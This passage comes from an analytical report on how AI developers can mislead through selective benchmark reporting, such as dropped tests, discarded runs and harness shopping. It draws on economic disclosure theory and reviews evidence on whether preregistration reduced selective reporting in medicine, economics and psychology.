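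Refusals complicate comparisons between companies too. OpenAI left the Fable models out of three science tests because they refused most of the questions. Including their low scores would have made OpenAI's own model, Astra, look better. On two other tests, OpenAI used Mythos scores in place of Fable's. On a medical test, it used answers from Opus 5 when Anthropic's safeguards blocked Fable 5.1, so the 58.1% listed for Fable 5.1 is partly Opus 5's score. OpenAI discloses each of these substitutions in footnotes.

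Google largely avoided this question for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), bases its conclusion about severe risks on tests of the previous model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and adds that Google's assessments found no material increase in the relevant abilities. Google's launch announcement, *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, describes significant gains in coding and reasoning and attributes them partly to rigorous training in cybersecurity. Its DeepSWE score rose from 65.3% to 73.7%, according to Vellum's *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*.

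Both documents could be right, since a model can improve at programming without becoming much better at attacking computers. But while Google published detailed coding results for 3.8 Flash, the model card gives no scores for it on the dangerous abilities and no description of how hard Google tried to find an increase in them.

### What a disclosed setup leaves out

Many researchers want developers to disclose their harnesses. Zhang and colleagues argue that agent scores from different models are not comparable without this disclosure, and they accept two kinds of comparison as valid. In the first, every model runs in a single named harness. In the second, evaluators run several models in several harnesses and report how much of the variation in scores comes from the models and how much from the harnesses. Disclosing harnesses would have explained many of the discrepancies in the September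 tables and would let outsiders rerun the tests.

Disclosing the settings of a published test would not reveal configuration shopping. Suppose the maker of qwen3-14b had privately run Parupudi's whole grid and then published one comparison, with digit labels and a fixed order of options. The company could disclose every setting for that comparison and apply the same harness to all 12 models, which satisfies the first of Zhang and colleagues' two conditions. Anyone who repeated the test would confirm that qwen3-14b came first. But the company would have left out the other 25 configurations, including 18 in which qwen3-14b lost.

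Comparing models across several harnesses would expose this, but testing five models in five harnesses takes 25 full evaluations instead of five. A developer could also try ten harnesses and publish only the results from the five that suit its model, so the reliability of the comparison still depends on how the harnesses were chosen.

Reports sometimes show by accident that a developer tried more than one setup. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier model Fable 5 includes a correction that changes the effort level at which the model "performed best" on the Vending-Bench benchmark from "max" to "high". Anthropic must have compared at least two levels to know which was best. The correction also shows that more effort does not always give a higher score, so readers can't assume that a result at maximum effort is a model's best, or that a developer reporting a lower setting has held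 its model back.

OpenAI tells readers somewhat more. By describing its score as "the maximum at any effort", it discloses that there were several results and that it reported the highest. In another footnote, it gives the extra instructions Astra received on a coding benchmark and says it did not optimise the prompt for that test. Few developers say anything about how they searched for the setup behind a score, and this statement is useful if true. But readers still don't know how many effort levels OpenAI tried, what Astra scored at the others, or whether OpenAI also compared harnesses.

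## Why a complete and truthful report can still mislead

A developer that drops benchmarks, discards runs or shops for a harness can publish a true result and leave out how it chose that result. One argument covers all of these cases:

1. What a result shows depends on how the developer selected it.
2. A form that describes only the selected result leaves out the selection.
3. The developer knows how it selected the result and gains by hiding this.
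4. So filling in the whole form does not make the report informative.

Completeness isn't enough to keep a report from misleading, though a complete report can still be useful in other ways. The claim that is easiest to dispute is that hiding how results were selected is beneficial. Economists have studied similar problems since around 1980, and in some of their models hiding bad news brings no benefit.

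### One attempt or fourteen

Suppose a test passes 80% of good models and 5% of bad ones. A reader who thinks a model is equally likely to be good or bad, and learns that it passed on its only attempt, should now believe that it is good with probability

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05) ≈ 94%.

Now suppose the developer could try 14 independent setups and report any pass. A bad model passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%, and a good model almost always does. A reader who sees a reported pass should therefore be only 1 / (1 + 0.51), or about 66%, confident that the model is good. Yet the report can be identical to one from a developer who tried only one setup. It describes one setup and one pass, and every statement in it is true.

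| Setups the developer could try | Chance a good model passes at least once | Chance a bad model passes at least once | Confidence after a reported pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5% | 94% |
| 2 | 96% | 10% | 91% |
| 5 | almost 100% | 23% | 82% |
| 14 | almost 100% | 51% | 66% |
| 50 | almost 100% | 92% | 52% |

These figures assume that the setups are independent. If a model that fails in one setup fails in all of them, the extra attempts make no difference and the figure stays at 94%. Real setups fall between these two cases.

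Readers usually don't know which row of the table applies. If half of developers try one setup and half try 14, regardless of how good their models are, a reader should be 76% confident in a reported pass. That is too low for developers that tried one setup and too high for those that tried 14, so readers trust the honest developers' results too little because the others selected from 14 setups.

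In this example, a developer whose model passed in one of the 14 setups could publish the same report as a developer whose model passed in 11. A run log would let readers tell a good model from a bad one. A good model should pass in about 11 setups and a bad one in about one, so if the log showed exactly one pass, the chance that the model was good would be less than one in ten million.

A standard could have developers report how many setups they tried. Existing standards mostly don't, although STREAM's item on ablations comes close. Reporting the number would help even if nobody could check it, because a developer that tried 14 setups and wrote "one" would be lying. Developers can currently mislead readers without lying, and some that are willing to do so would presumably hesitate to state a false number.

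### Why hiding a result should not pay

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product of uncertain quality. The salesman can conceal any of them but can't misstate them, perhaps because of truth-in-advertising laws. A developer that games a report is in the same position.

Suppose each developer has one test score, and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If every developer below 50 stays silent, readers will assume that a silent developer scored 25 on average. A developer with 40 then does better by publishing. Once everyone above 25 publishes, readers will assume that a silent developer scored 12.5 on average, so a developer with 20 publishes too. This continues until only a developer with zero has no reason to publish. Economists call this unravelling.

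In Milgrom's proof, the salesman never gives a report that makes buyers think worse of the product than the full data would, because he could give them the full data instead. So their estimates are never too low. But buyers who understand his strategy can't be wrong on average, so their estimates can't be too high either. This means the salesman gains nothing by withholding relevant information. The economist Sanford Grossman reached the same result independently.

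If this applied to Norwell, it would gain nothing by leaving out the rival's 71%. Readers would notice that Norwell had not published the rival's score in Norwell's harness and assume that the rival was ahead.

Accounting slides from Duke University (2025) list two assumptions behind the result: disclosure costs nothing, and the market knows that the manager always has information. In Milgrom's stronger version of the second assumption, buyers can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," but readers of an AI model report can't.

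Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each missing fact is no better than the worst one shown. Readers could discount Norwell's eight-row table in the same way if they knew Norwell had run 20 benchmarks.

### Why hiding a result often pays anyway

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers withhold information that would affect a company's share price but not its future earnings. In one, investors don't know whether a manager has any information to disclose, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

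The effect is large in the example of scores from 0 to 100. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer never ran the test, and that readers know this. Let t be the score, as a fraction of 100, below which developers stay silent. A developer with exactly this score must be indifferent between publishing it and being taken for an average silent developer, so

t = (½ × ½ + ½ × t × t/2) / (½ + ½ × t).

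The solution is t = √2 − 1, or about 41 on a 100-point scale. Developers that score below 41 withhold their scores, and readers treat each of them as if it had scored 41, although their true average is about 21. Even if only 10% of developers have no score, those that score below 24 still withhold theirs. Unravelling is complete, meaning that every developer with a score reports it, only when readers are certain that the test took place.

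*Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2022) says that an analyst needs "plausible deniability" to hide results. AI developers have plenty of it, because readers can't tell, for example, whether Norwell ever ran the rival's model in its own harness, how many private benchmarks it has, or whether it repeated a run.

However, hidden testing doesn't always prevent unravelling. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* analyses a researcher whose effort the reader can't observe. In equilibrium, the researcher does more research than if the reader could observe it, and discloses all the results. A reader who can work out how much research was worth doing will assume that a researcher who reports less is hiding results.

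This reasoning fails if the researcher decides after each result whether to continue. The reader then generally can't deduce how many experiments took place, as Felgenhauer (2021) points out in *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration*. AI developers can stop as soon as they get a score they like, so their readers are usually in this position.

A developer that can hide bad results also has a reason to prefer noisy tests. Norwell's best run of ten was 3.2 points too high on average with 500 tasks, and would be about seven points too high with 100 tasks of the same kind.

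### When selected evidence is still good evidence

Selection doesn't always harm readers. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) compares randomly chosen results with the highest results from a larger set whose size readers know. In one example, a student picks which exam questions to answer from a batch. The student's answers will be better than usual, but a teacher who knows the size of the batch can allow for that.

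The shape of the noise determines whether the teacher learns more or less than from random questions. Normally distributed noise makes the selected results more informative, because the highest of several draws varies less than a single draw. If readers know that Norwell published the best of ten runs, they can subtract the expected 3.2-point inflation to get an estimate with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, about 0.59 times the 2.05 points for a single run. Averaging all ten runs would lower the standard deviation further, to 0.65 points.

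Exponential noise occasionally produces a very high score, so selecting the best result makes the reported scores less informative. The best of ten draws varies about 24% more than a single draw.

This theorem doesn't cover pass-or-fail results, but the earlier example shows that selection can help there too. Suppose a buyer accepts every model with a reported pass and rejects the others. With one attempt per model, the buyer is wrong 12.5% of the time. With two attempts, the error rate falls to about 7%, because far fewer good models fail by chance. With 14 attempts, it rises to about 26%, because half of the bad models pass.

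All of this depends on the reader knowing the number of attempts. A reader who assumes one run when Norwell made ten will overrate its model by 3.2 points, and a reader who makes the opposite mistake will underrate it by the same amount. Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty about the number of attempts tends to hurt the reader, although selected results can still be better than random ones.

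They also find a case in which developers would want to give up the freedom to select. When the noise follows one particular distribution, a reader who knows how much selection took place discounts it exactly. The researcher gains nothing from the extra attempts but has still spent resources on them, and so would benefit from being able to make a believable promise not to run them. An honest AI developer has a similar interest in proving how many runs it made.

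### What a commitment in advance adds

Kasy and Spiess study one way to make such a promise, the pre-analysis plan, in which researchers describe in detail, before seeing their data, how they will analyse it. In a simple version of their model, a drug company may run a trial at each of two sites. The first trial has a 90% chance of taking place and the second has a 50% chance, and the regulator doesn't know which trials took place.

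The company can submit either trial or the two combined. If the regulator judges the submission at the usual 5% significance level, a useless drug gets through about 11% of the time when both trials have taken place. The regulator could refuse any application without both trials, but one of the trials is missing 55% of the time, so this would reject even an excellent drug at least that often.

A plan lets the company use what it knows. If it knows that the second site won't open, it can commit to the first site alone. If it gave that explanation only after seeing the data, nobody would have reason to believe it, since a company with a bad result from the second site would say the same thing. Kasy and Spiess show that under the best rule, the company chooses a valid test in advance, and the regulator then assumes the worst about any result the test needs that the company doesn't report. If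 Norwell had committed to eight benchmarks under this rule, a missing score would count as a loss.

Williams is more sceptical about plans in *Preregistration and Incentives*. If the researcher and the reader start out equally informed, the reader knows which results to expect in a report and distrusts one that omits them. A plan is then unnecessary and may prevent the researcher from learning something useful. A plan helps when the researcher knows more than the reader. For example, naming one outcome as the most important before the results arrive is a credible sign of confidence in it. AI developers know more about their own models than their readers do, so Williams's reasoning supports plans in their case.

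But developers may know too much about a result before they register a plan. Williams treats pilot studies as useful because researchers can learn from them how to design a better main study. Felgenhauer wants pre-trials to be expensive because researchers can use them to get around preregistration. Which view applies depends on how much the researcher already knows about the main study's results. A psychologist who runs a pilot must still recruit new participants for the main study. A developer that runs a public benchmark privately and then registers the same benchmark, model and configuration already knows the score to within a point or two, so registration only adds a date to a result the developer has already selected.

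Felgenhauer also shows that preregistration can lower the quality of published research by leading researchers to fake results instead of reporting only the positive ones. In this model, an editor accepts any positive finding. A researcher can run experiments that are right 80% of the time or fake a positive result, which takes more resources. In one numerical case, the researcher values a false publication at 70% of a true one. Without preregistration, the researcher runs up to four experiments and gives up if none is positive. With preregistration, the researcher can run only one experiment and fakes a positive result if it fails. The quality of what the editor publishes then falls from 0.204 to zero, on a scale where 0.5 is perfect.

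Small changes in the assumptions would change this result. If the researcher valued a false publication at 68% instead, the model's formulas imply that preregistration would improve quality from 0.252 to 0.3. Raising the cost of faking from 0.75 to 0.76 would also prevent the fraud. Faking a score is riskier for an AI developer on a public benchmark because outsiders can rerun it, so Felgenhauer's warning is more relevant to private benchmarks.

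### Can experts discount the claims themselves?

Expert readers may already assume that a launch table is flattering and adjust for it. Their scepticism can change what companies disclose. In the model in Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, companies withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether a company has information. Engineers who hear from colleagues that a developer ran a certain test are in a similar position to those investors.

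But without that knowledge, a sceptical reader can only apply an average discount. The expert in the example above who settles on 76% is right on average but can't tell the developer that deserves 94% from the one that deserves 66%, and so can't help a buyer choose between them.

Experiments also suggest that many readers don't make enough allowance for what a report leaves out. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which some players held private information, which they could disclose or withhold, and others had to guess it. The informed players disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the guessers were not sceptical enough when information was withheld unless they received repeated feedback, and the informed players, on average, correctly predicted how the guessers would react. Readers of model reports rarely get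 that feedback, because unreported runs seldom come to light.

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways to mislead, withholding evidence altogether and choosing which evidence to show. Choosing often distorted more, and some readers partly ignored that the evidence they saw had been chosen. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment based on an earlier model by Di Tillio and colleagues. The players acting as researchers behaved as predicted, but those evaluating them did not. The researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

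These were simplified games, and professional AI evaluators may do better. But customers and journalists also read launch tables, and a developer can profit from misleading them even if no expert is fooled.

### Does a standard at least make deception costlier?

An imperfect standard can still help if it makes deception take more work. If the extra work reduced the number of setups a developer could try from 14 to five, a reported pass would justify 82% confidence instead of 66%. Requiring five runs for every published score has this effect, because each attempt at a lucky score then takes five times as many runs.

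For most disclosure fields, a developer describes only the published run, which takes the same effort whether it made one run or 50. The form therefore adds the same work for honest and selective developers, and doesn't make another hidden attempt any harder. A requirement discourages selective reporting only if each extra attempt adds work or raises the developer's chance of being exposed.

Even well-aimed penalties have limits. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik studies a sender who is penalized for misrepresenting private information. A larger penalty changes how much the reader learns, but whatever its size, the sender almost always exaggerates, and some senders of different quality make the same top claim. In *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind*, Jagadeesan and Viviano (2025) conclude that when researchers can manipulate findings, the best publication policy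 still lets some manipulated results through.

Forcing developers to reveal everything could reduce how much they test. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* finds that compulsory disclosure can be harmful because researchers no longer have to prove their honesty by doing extra work, which is sometimes socially useful. Herresthal's *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* finds that a decision maker does at least as well when a biased adviser tests privately rather than publicly, if their preferences differ enough. A developer that had to publish every test of dangerous abilities might avoid tests that could produce bad news. This is a good reason to also require a minimum amount of testing, but it doesn't make a selective report more informative.

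### Completeness as a target

A complete report may be a sign of candour when nobody is grading completeness. Once graders publish scores, a company can raise its score by assigning someone to fill in the easy fields. Selective developers can fill in those fields too, so readers can't use them to identify the honest ones. If nearly every developer gets full marks, readers learn almost nothing from a perfect score.

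STREAM's grades could be vulnerable to selective reporting. A developer could leave blank the three criteria that might reveal an unreported result and still earn 25 of the 28 points (89%). STREAM warns against reading a grade as a verdict on safety, but a buyer comparing an 89% report with a 60% one may well trust the first more. If both developers were equally selective about which results they reported, the grade has made that buyer worse off.

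The Psychonomic Society's *You must tug that thread*, an opinion piece about preregistration in psychology, similarly argues that even a well-designed reform can backfire if its supporters oversell it. This is an argument about incentives, not a measurement.

There is no good evidence yet that AI developers treat completeness as a target. STREAM's drafters graded reports that predate the standard. Scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index have fallen, which is weak evidence against the idea, since filling in more fields would tend to raise them. Better evidence would come from grading the same companies' reports before and after they adopt a standard. If their total grades rose while the fields that could expose unreported runs stayed empty, and outsiders who reran the tests found the scores no more reliable than before, the higher grades would reflect only fuller paperwork.

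## Whether committing to a plan in advance reduces selective reporting

In theory, a plan published before the tests lets readers notice what a developer's report leaves out. For about 20 years, medical researchers have had to register their trials in advance, and many psychologists and economists now register their studies too. The evidence from these fields on whether this works is mixed. Several good studies found little effect from registration alone. Detailed plans seem to help more, and so do journals that accept an article before its results exist.

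### How registration became compulsory in medicine

A trial registration is a public record of who can take part in a trial, which treatments the researchers will compare, and what the primary outcome is. The primary outcome is the one measure by which the researchers will judge the trial. For example, a trial of a heart drug might record deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and cholesterol. If the researchers name deaths as the primary outcome before they see any results, they can't easily claim later that the trial was about cholesterol.

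A 1997 US law called for a national registry, and ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000. Outside cancer medicine, few researchers used it at first. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which represents many leading journals, announced that its members would consider only registered trials for publication. Researchers who started a trial from July 2005 had to register it before enrolling the first patient, and those with older trials had until 13 September to register them. Registrations rose by 73% between May and October 2005, according to Ganguli in *A Question of Quality*.

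In 2007 Congress required many drug trials to be registered. The organisation running a trial has until 21 days after the start to register it, so the law doesn't strictly require registration in advance, as Decker and Ottaviani (2023) point out in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*. The organisation must also post the results within a year of collecting the main data. The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, but by April 2023 the regulator had sent only four notices of non-compliance and collected no fines. Researchers don't have to include a plan for analysing the data. They can also edit an entry at any time, although the earlier versions stay public.

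### Fifty-five heart trials

The largest change appears in heart trials. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published in 2000 or later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

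Researchers in 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Kaplan and Irvin argue that without a declared primary outcome, almost half of these trials might have been able to report a positive result, not far below the earlier 57%.

But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out tougher comparators in later trials as an explanation, because about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. Other explanations remain possible. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add. The institute was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

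The outcomes also changed. Going by the descriptions in Kaplan and Irvin's tables, 16 of the 30 earlier trials judged a treatment by an intermediate sign, such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with four of the 25 later ones. A drug can improve these signs without preventing heart attacks, but this shift doesn't seem to explain why fewer of the later trials found a benefit. Among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks or similar events, seven of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with one of the 21 later ones.

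Timing is a bigger problem for the registration theory. According to the same tables, 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before the registry opened in 2000. Their researchers probably couldn't have registered at the outset, and Kaplan and Irvin required only that they registered before publication. Registering halfway through a trial still commits researchers to a plan if nobody yet knows which treatment is doing better, but registering just before publication commits them to very little. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show that registration caused the change.

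### The same drugs, tested by different funders

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids some of these problems by comparing trials of the same drugs. The antidepressant Effexor did better than its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

Oostrom extended this comparison to 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. A drug's reported advantage over the others in its trial was 49% larger when its maker was involved than in trials of the same drugs without the maker. Differences in dosage, length, patients' ages and other recorded features explained about 4% of this sponsorship effect, though the margin of error allows for as much as 45%.

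Unpublished trials seem to explain much more of the sponsorship effect. Oostrom obtained results from 77 of them and found that sponsored trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug had done well, a pattern that was much weaker in trials with other funding. To estimate how many trials were missing, Oostrom looked up 163 similar antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. Oostrom's data included results for only 23% of them, which suggests that about four trials took place for every visible one. Adding the missing trials back removes 50% to 90% of the sponsorship effect, depending on how many Oostrom adds. These figures assume that the missing trials resemble the 77 known ones, which nobody can check.

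If companies exaggerate their drugs' benefits mainly by not publishing trials with unfavorable results, registration should help, because it creates a public record of every trial. The sponsorship effect shrank from 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 to 0.07 in later ones. It was also about zero in trials listed on ClinicalTrials.gov, compared with 0.19 in the others. The second comparison is weak evidence, since only 12% of the sample was on the registry and the difference was significant only at the 10% level.

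This is better evidence than the heart trials provide. Improved medical care, for example, is unlikely to explain why the gap between funders narrowed, because it should affect trials of the same drug similarly whoever pays for them. But the law requiring companies to post their results also dates from this period, and Oostrom says its effect is hard to separate from that of registration.

### A jump at the 5% threshold

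Researchers can also look for selective reporting in p-values. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. By convention, a result is significant if its p-value is below 5%. This threshold is arbitrary, so p-values just below 5% should be about as common as those just above it. A surplus just below 5% suggests that somebody hid nonsignificant results or adjusted the analysis until the result became significant (p-hacking).

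Decker and Ottaviani examined 10,120 p-values for the primary outcomes of 4,810 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov. Among trials registered after they began, results that were barely significant were 54% more common than results that barely missed significance. This jump came mainly from trials whose registration was delayed by more than a tenth of their length, which gave researchers more opportunity to see how the trial was going. There was no statistically significant jump among trials registered in advance. Neither group showed a jump for secondary outcomes, which matter less for a drug's approval and so give researchers less reason to manipulate them.

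On-time trials were more likely to have independent monitoring committees and other safeguards, so perhaps careful researchers register on time and would have reported honestly anyway. Decker and Ottaviani adjusted for these safeguards and also compared trials by the same sponsor, and the difference remained. The difference therefore isn't only due to honest companies registering on time and dishonest ones registering late. A single company might still register promptly when it has little reason to tamper with a trial and later when it has more.

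Only 43.5% of the relevant trials had posted any results, and only 9.5% had posted an exact p-value that the study could use. A test for jumps at the threshold would also miss a sponsor that hid only its worst results, because these lie far from the threshold.

Fang, Gordon and Humphreys asked whether the journals' 2005 rule changed the p-values in medical articles. Humphreys announced the project on the statistician Gelman's blog (Gelman, 2014), registered the analysis plan before looking at the data and invited readers to guess the result. In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2022) describe the unpublished study as finding no evidence of a change near the thresholds.

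The blog's readers had raised objections before any results existed. One said that yearly data were too coarse to separate the rule's effect from that of anything else that happened in 2005. Another suggested using journals without the rule as a comparison, and thought that editors might still prefer significant results even from registered trials. Medical articles also tend to round p-values to figures such as 0.05 or 0.04, which makes it harder to see how they are distributed near the threshold.

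This null finding is compatible with Decker and Ottaviani's. They studied results that sponsors posted on the registry, where no editor chooses which ones appear. If journal editors still prefer significant results, published results could look the same as before even if researchers report individual trials more honestly. Evidence from cancer research fits this explanation. EASE's *Effect of oncology trial registration on published findings* (2010) summarises a study by Rasmussen, Lee and Bero that compared published reports of registered and unregistered trials of new cancer drugs. Registration alone did not seem to reduce favourable findings, and most registered cancer trials remained unpublished.

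### Economists with and without a full plan

Economists' records make it possible to study the effect of registering an experiment separately from the effect of planning its analysis in advance. The American Economic Association opened a registry for randomised experiments in 2013. A basic entry announces the study and may list its main outcomes. Researchers can also attach a pre-analysis plan covering their hypotheses, data cleaning and statistical models.

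Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on such experiments, published in 15 leading journals between 2018 and 2021. Among results close to the 5% threshold, those from registered studies were only 1.8 percentage points less likely to be significant, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The figures imply a margin of error from about seven points less likely to four points more likely, so a modest benefit is possible. Journals also seemed to favour significant results almost equally in both groups. A significant result was 1.65 times as likely to be published as an insignificant one if the study was registered, and 1.67 times as likely if it wasn't.

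Attaching a full plan made more difference than registration alone. Among registered studies, results near the significance threshold were about ten percentage points less likely to be significant if the researchers had attached a plan. Publication also favored significant results less. They were 1.38 times as likely to be published as insignificant results when there was a plan, and 2.09 times as likely when there wasn't.

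Researchers chose whether to write a plan, and those who did may be more careful anyway. Brodeur and colleagues adjusted for the journal and for author characteristics such as where they trained, but those adjustments can't account for carefulness. They also counted a study as registered if its registry entry came before the experiment ended. Only 29 articles met the stricter test of registering before the experiment began. Some of the others may have registered after seeing part of their data, so the results could understate what early registration achieves.

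Registration may have improved these articles in another way, by making authors feel obliged to report more of what they had listed. Registered studies reported 59 test results on average, compared with 48 in the others. These articles also had less selective reporting to prevent than other kinds of economic research. In an earlier study of a common non-experimental method, significant results were 4.72 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

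*Research Registries* (Abrams, Libgober and List, 2020) studied the same registry. According to Decker and Ottaviani, a later version of the paper found no effect of registration on signs of p-hacking in a random sample of economics experiments.

### Matched pairs in psychology

van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 others. The preregistered studies had each earned a badge from a journal or a $1,000 prize. The researchers paired each one with an unregistered article from the same year that cited many of the same sources. They expected fewer positive results from the preregistered studies but found almost no difference, with 69% positive in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others.

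The preregistered studies did seem better planned. Their median sample was 216 people, compared with 116 in the other studies, and they were more than twice as likely to include a calculation of the sample size needed. Larger samples make it easier to detect real effects, which could have raised the share of positive results and masked a reduction in selective reporting. But when van den Akker and colleagues adjusted for sample size, they still found no difference.

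Self-selection can't easily explain the result either. More conscientious researchers are probably more likely to preregister, which should have made preregistration look better than it is.

Two features of the comparison make the null finding less convincing. The margin of error is wide enough that preregistration could lower the share of positive results from 68% to roughly 55%, or raise it to roughly 79%. The researchers also counted the results that matched registered hypotheses in preregistered studies, but nearly every result in the results section of the others, because it is often hard to tell which hypotheses an unregistered article was meant to test. Minor results are probably less often positive than central ones, so including them may have lowered the unregistered studies' share and hidden a real difference.

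Other comparisons found larger gaps. In one, 64% of preregistered articles had positive results, compared with 79% of the others, and in another the figures were 48% and 66%. But both counted Registered Reports, a stricter format, as preregistered. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) relies partly on this literature when it states that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. It also cites work by van den Akker, whose matched comparison found no significant difference in effect sizes or null results. The evidence for ordinary preregistration in psychology is weaker than the paper's statement suggests.

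### Accepting an article before its results exist

For a Registered Report, researchers send a journal their introduction and methods before they collect data. Reviewers can ask for changes to the plan. If the editors approve it, they promise to publish the article whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan. The researchers then have much less to gain from a positive result.

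*An Excess of Positive Results*, a 2021 study by Scheel and colleagues, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary articles. Of the Registered Reports, 44% supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of the ordinary articles.

This gap probably overstates the effect of the format, because researchers choose when to use it. They may prefer it for ideas they doubt, since an ordinary journal might reject a null result. Many Registered Reports also repeat earlier studies. *Registered Reports*, an early article in favour of the format, presents it as a partial solution to the lack of incentives to replicate studies. A researcher who tries to replicate a surprising finding may well expect the replication to fail.

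A rough calculation suggests that the choice of hypotheses can't explain the whole gap. Suppose that every study has a 90% chance of detecting a true effect and a 5% chance of a false positive. If 44% of results are positive, then about 46% of the hypotheses are true, because

0.46 × 0.90 + 0.54 × 0.05 ≈ 0.44.

But even if every hypothesis in the ordinary articles were true, only 90% of the results would be positive. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would have to test almost only true hypotheses and almost never miss an effect, and many psychology studies are too small to detect effects that reliably. The calculation assumes one test per hypothesis. Scheel and colleagues also counted partly supported hypotheses as positive, according to van den Akker and colleagues, which makes a high figure somewhat easier to reach.

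Replication projects offer another check because they test the same hypothesis twice. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* (Ellis, 2022) lists several. In one, 36% of 97 psychology studies with positive results produced a significant effect in the same direction when repeated. In another, 62% of 21 social science studies from *Nature* and *Science* did. These drops can't come from researchers choosing riskier hypotheses, although some repeated studies may have differed from the originals in ways that mattered.

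Replications support the view that ordinary articles contain too many positive results, but they are less informative about how much Registered Reports reduce the problem. Measuring the reduction would require comparing Registered Reports with ordinary articles on similar questions. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, set out to build a database for this purpose and noted that there had been relatively little evidence on whether the format works as intended.

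### Why some commitments work better than others

The studies differ in what researchers committed to, whether they had to, and whether they could expect to publish a disappointing result.

| Study | What researchers committed to | Compulsory? | Publication assured? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and Irvin | Outcomes | Yes | Nearly | Benefit in 57% of trials before, 8% after |
| Oostrom | Outcomes | At leading journals from 2005 | No | Sponsorship effect of 0.22 before, 0.07 after |
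| Decker and Ottaviani | Outcomes | Yes, but weakly enforced | No | Jump at 5% only without advance registration |
| Brodeur and colleagues, registration alone | A general description | At some journals | No | No clear difference |
| Brodeur and colleagues, with a full plan | Hypotheses and analysis | No | No | About 10 points fewer narrowly significant results |
| van den Akker and colleagues | Hypotheses and analysis, in varying detail | No | No | 69% positive with preregistration, 68% without |
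| *An Excess of Positive Results* | A plan reviewed by the journal | No | Yes | 44% positive in Registered Reports, 96% in others |

The economics results are the best evidence that detail matters, because they compare registered studies with and without a full plan. Ellis describes an experiment that helps explain why. Seventy teams tested the same nine hypotheses on the same set of brain scans, but no two analysed the data in the same way, and their results varied widely. Registering only a hypothesis would have left each team free to choose among all those analyses. Readers also need detail to compare an article with its plan, according to *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025), which notes that some preregistrations contain only a basic study design.

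This may also be why simple registration seems to work better in medicine than in economics. Antidepressant trials, for instance, mostly use the same rating scale, so a researcher who has named the outcome has settled much of the analysis. Economists have fewer standard outcomes, so naming an outcome leaves more of the analysis to decide.

Plans can also fail because researchers already know the results when they write them, and *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tests a way to prevent this. Researchers who use language models to label data can try different configurations until the labels support their hypothesis. The proposed rule requires them to commit to one configuration and run it on the next eligible model, which doesn't exist yet. In a preregistered experiment with two labelling tasks, this prevented much of the manipulation. Committing to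 whichever configuration had worked best on the current model weakened the protection only slightly. The experiment tested the procedure, so it doesn't show whether researchers would follow the rule.

Making registration mandatory mainly affects how many researchers register. The 2005 deadline brought a rush of registrations because researchers wanted to publish, whereas a voluntary system lets those with the most to hide opt out. But a requirement achieves less if nobody enforces it. The American Economic Association's journals have required registration for field experiments since January 2018, yet only 35% of the test results that Brodeur and colleagues collected from those journals came from studies registered before the experiment ended. A mandate also doesn't make vague entries more specific, which may be one reason Fang, Gordon and Humphreys found no effect from the medical journals'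 rule.

The two largest drops in positive results occurred where researchers could expect to publish whatever they found. Editors had promised to publish the Registered Reports, and an earlier analysis had found that 97% of the heart institute's large trials reached publication. This fits the idea that researchers report more honestly when they aren't rewarded for good news. But the groups also differed most in other ways in these two comparisons, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the size of the drops suggests.

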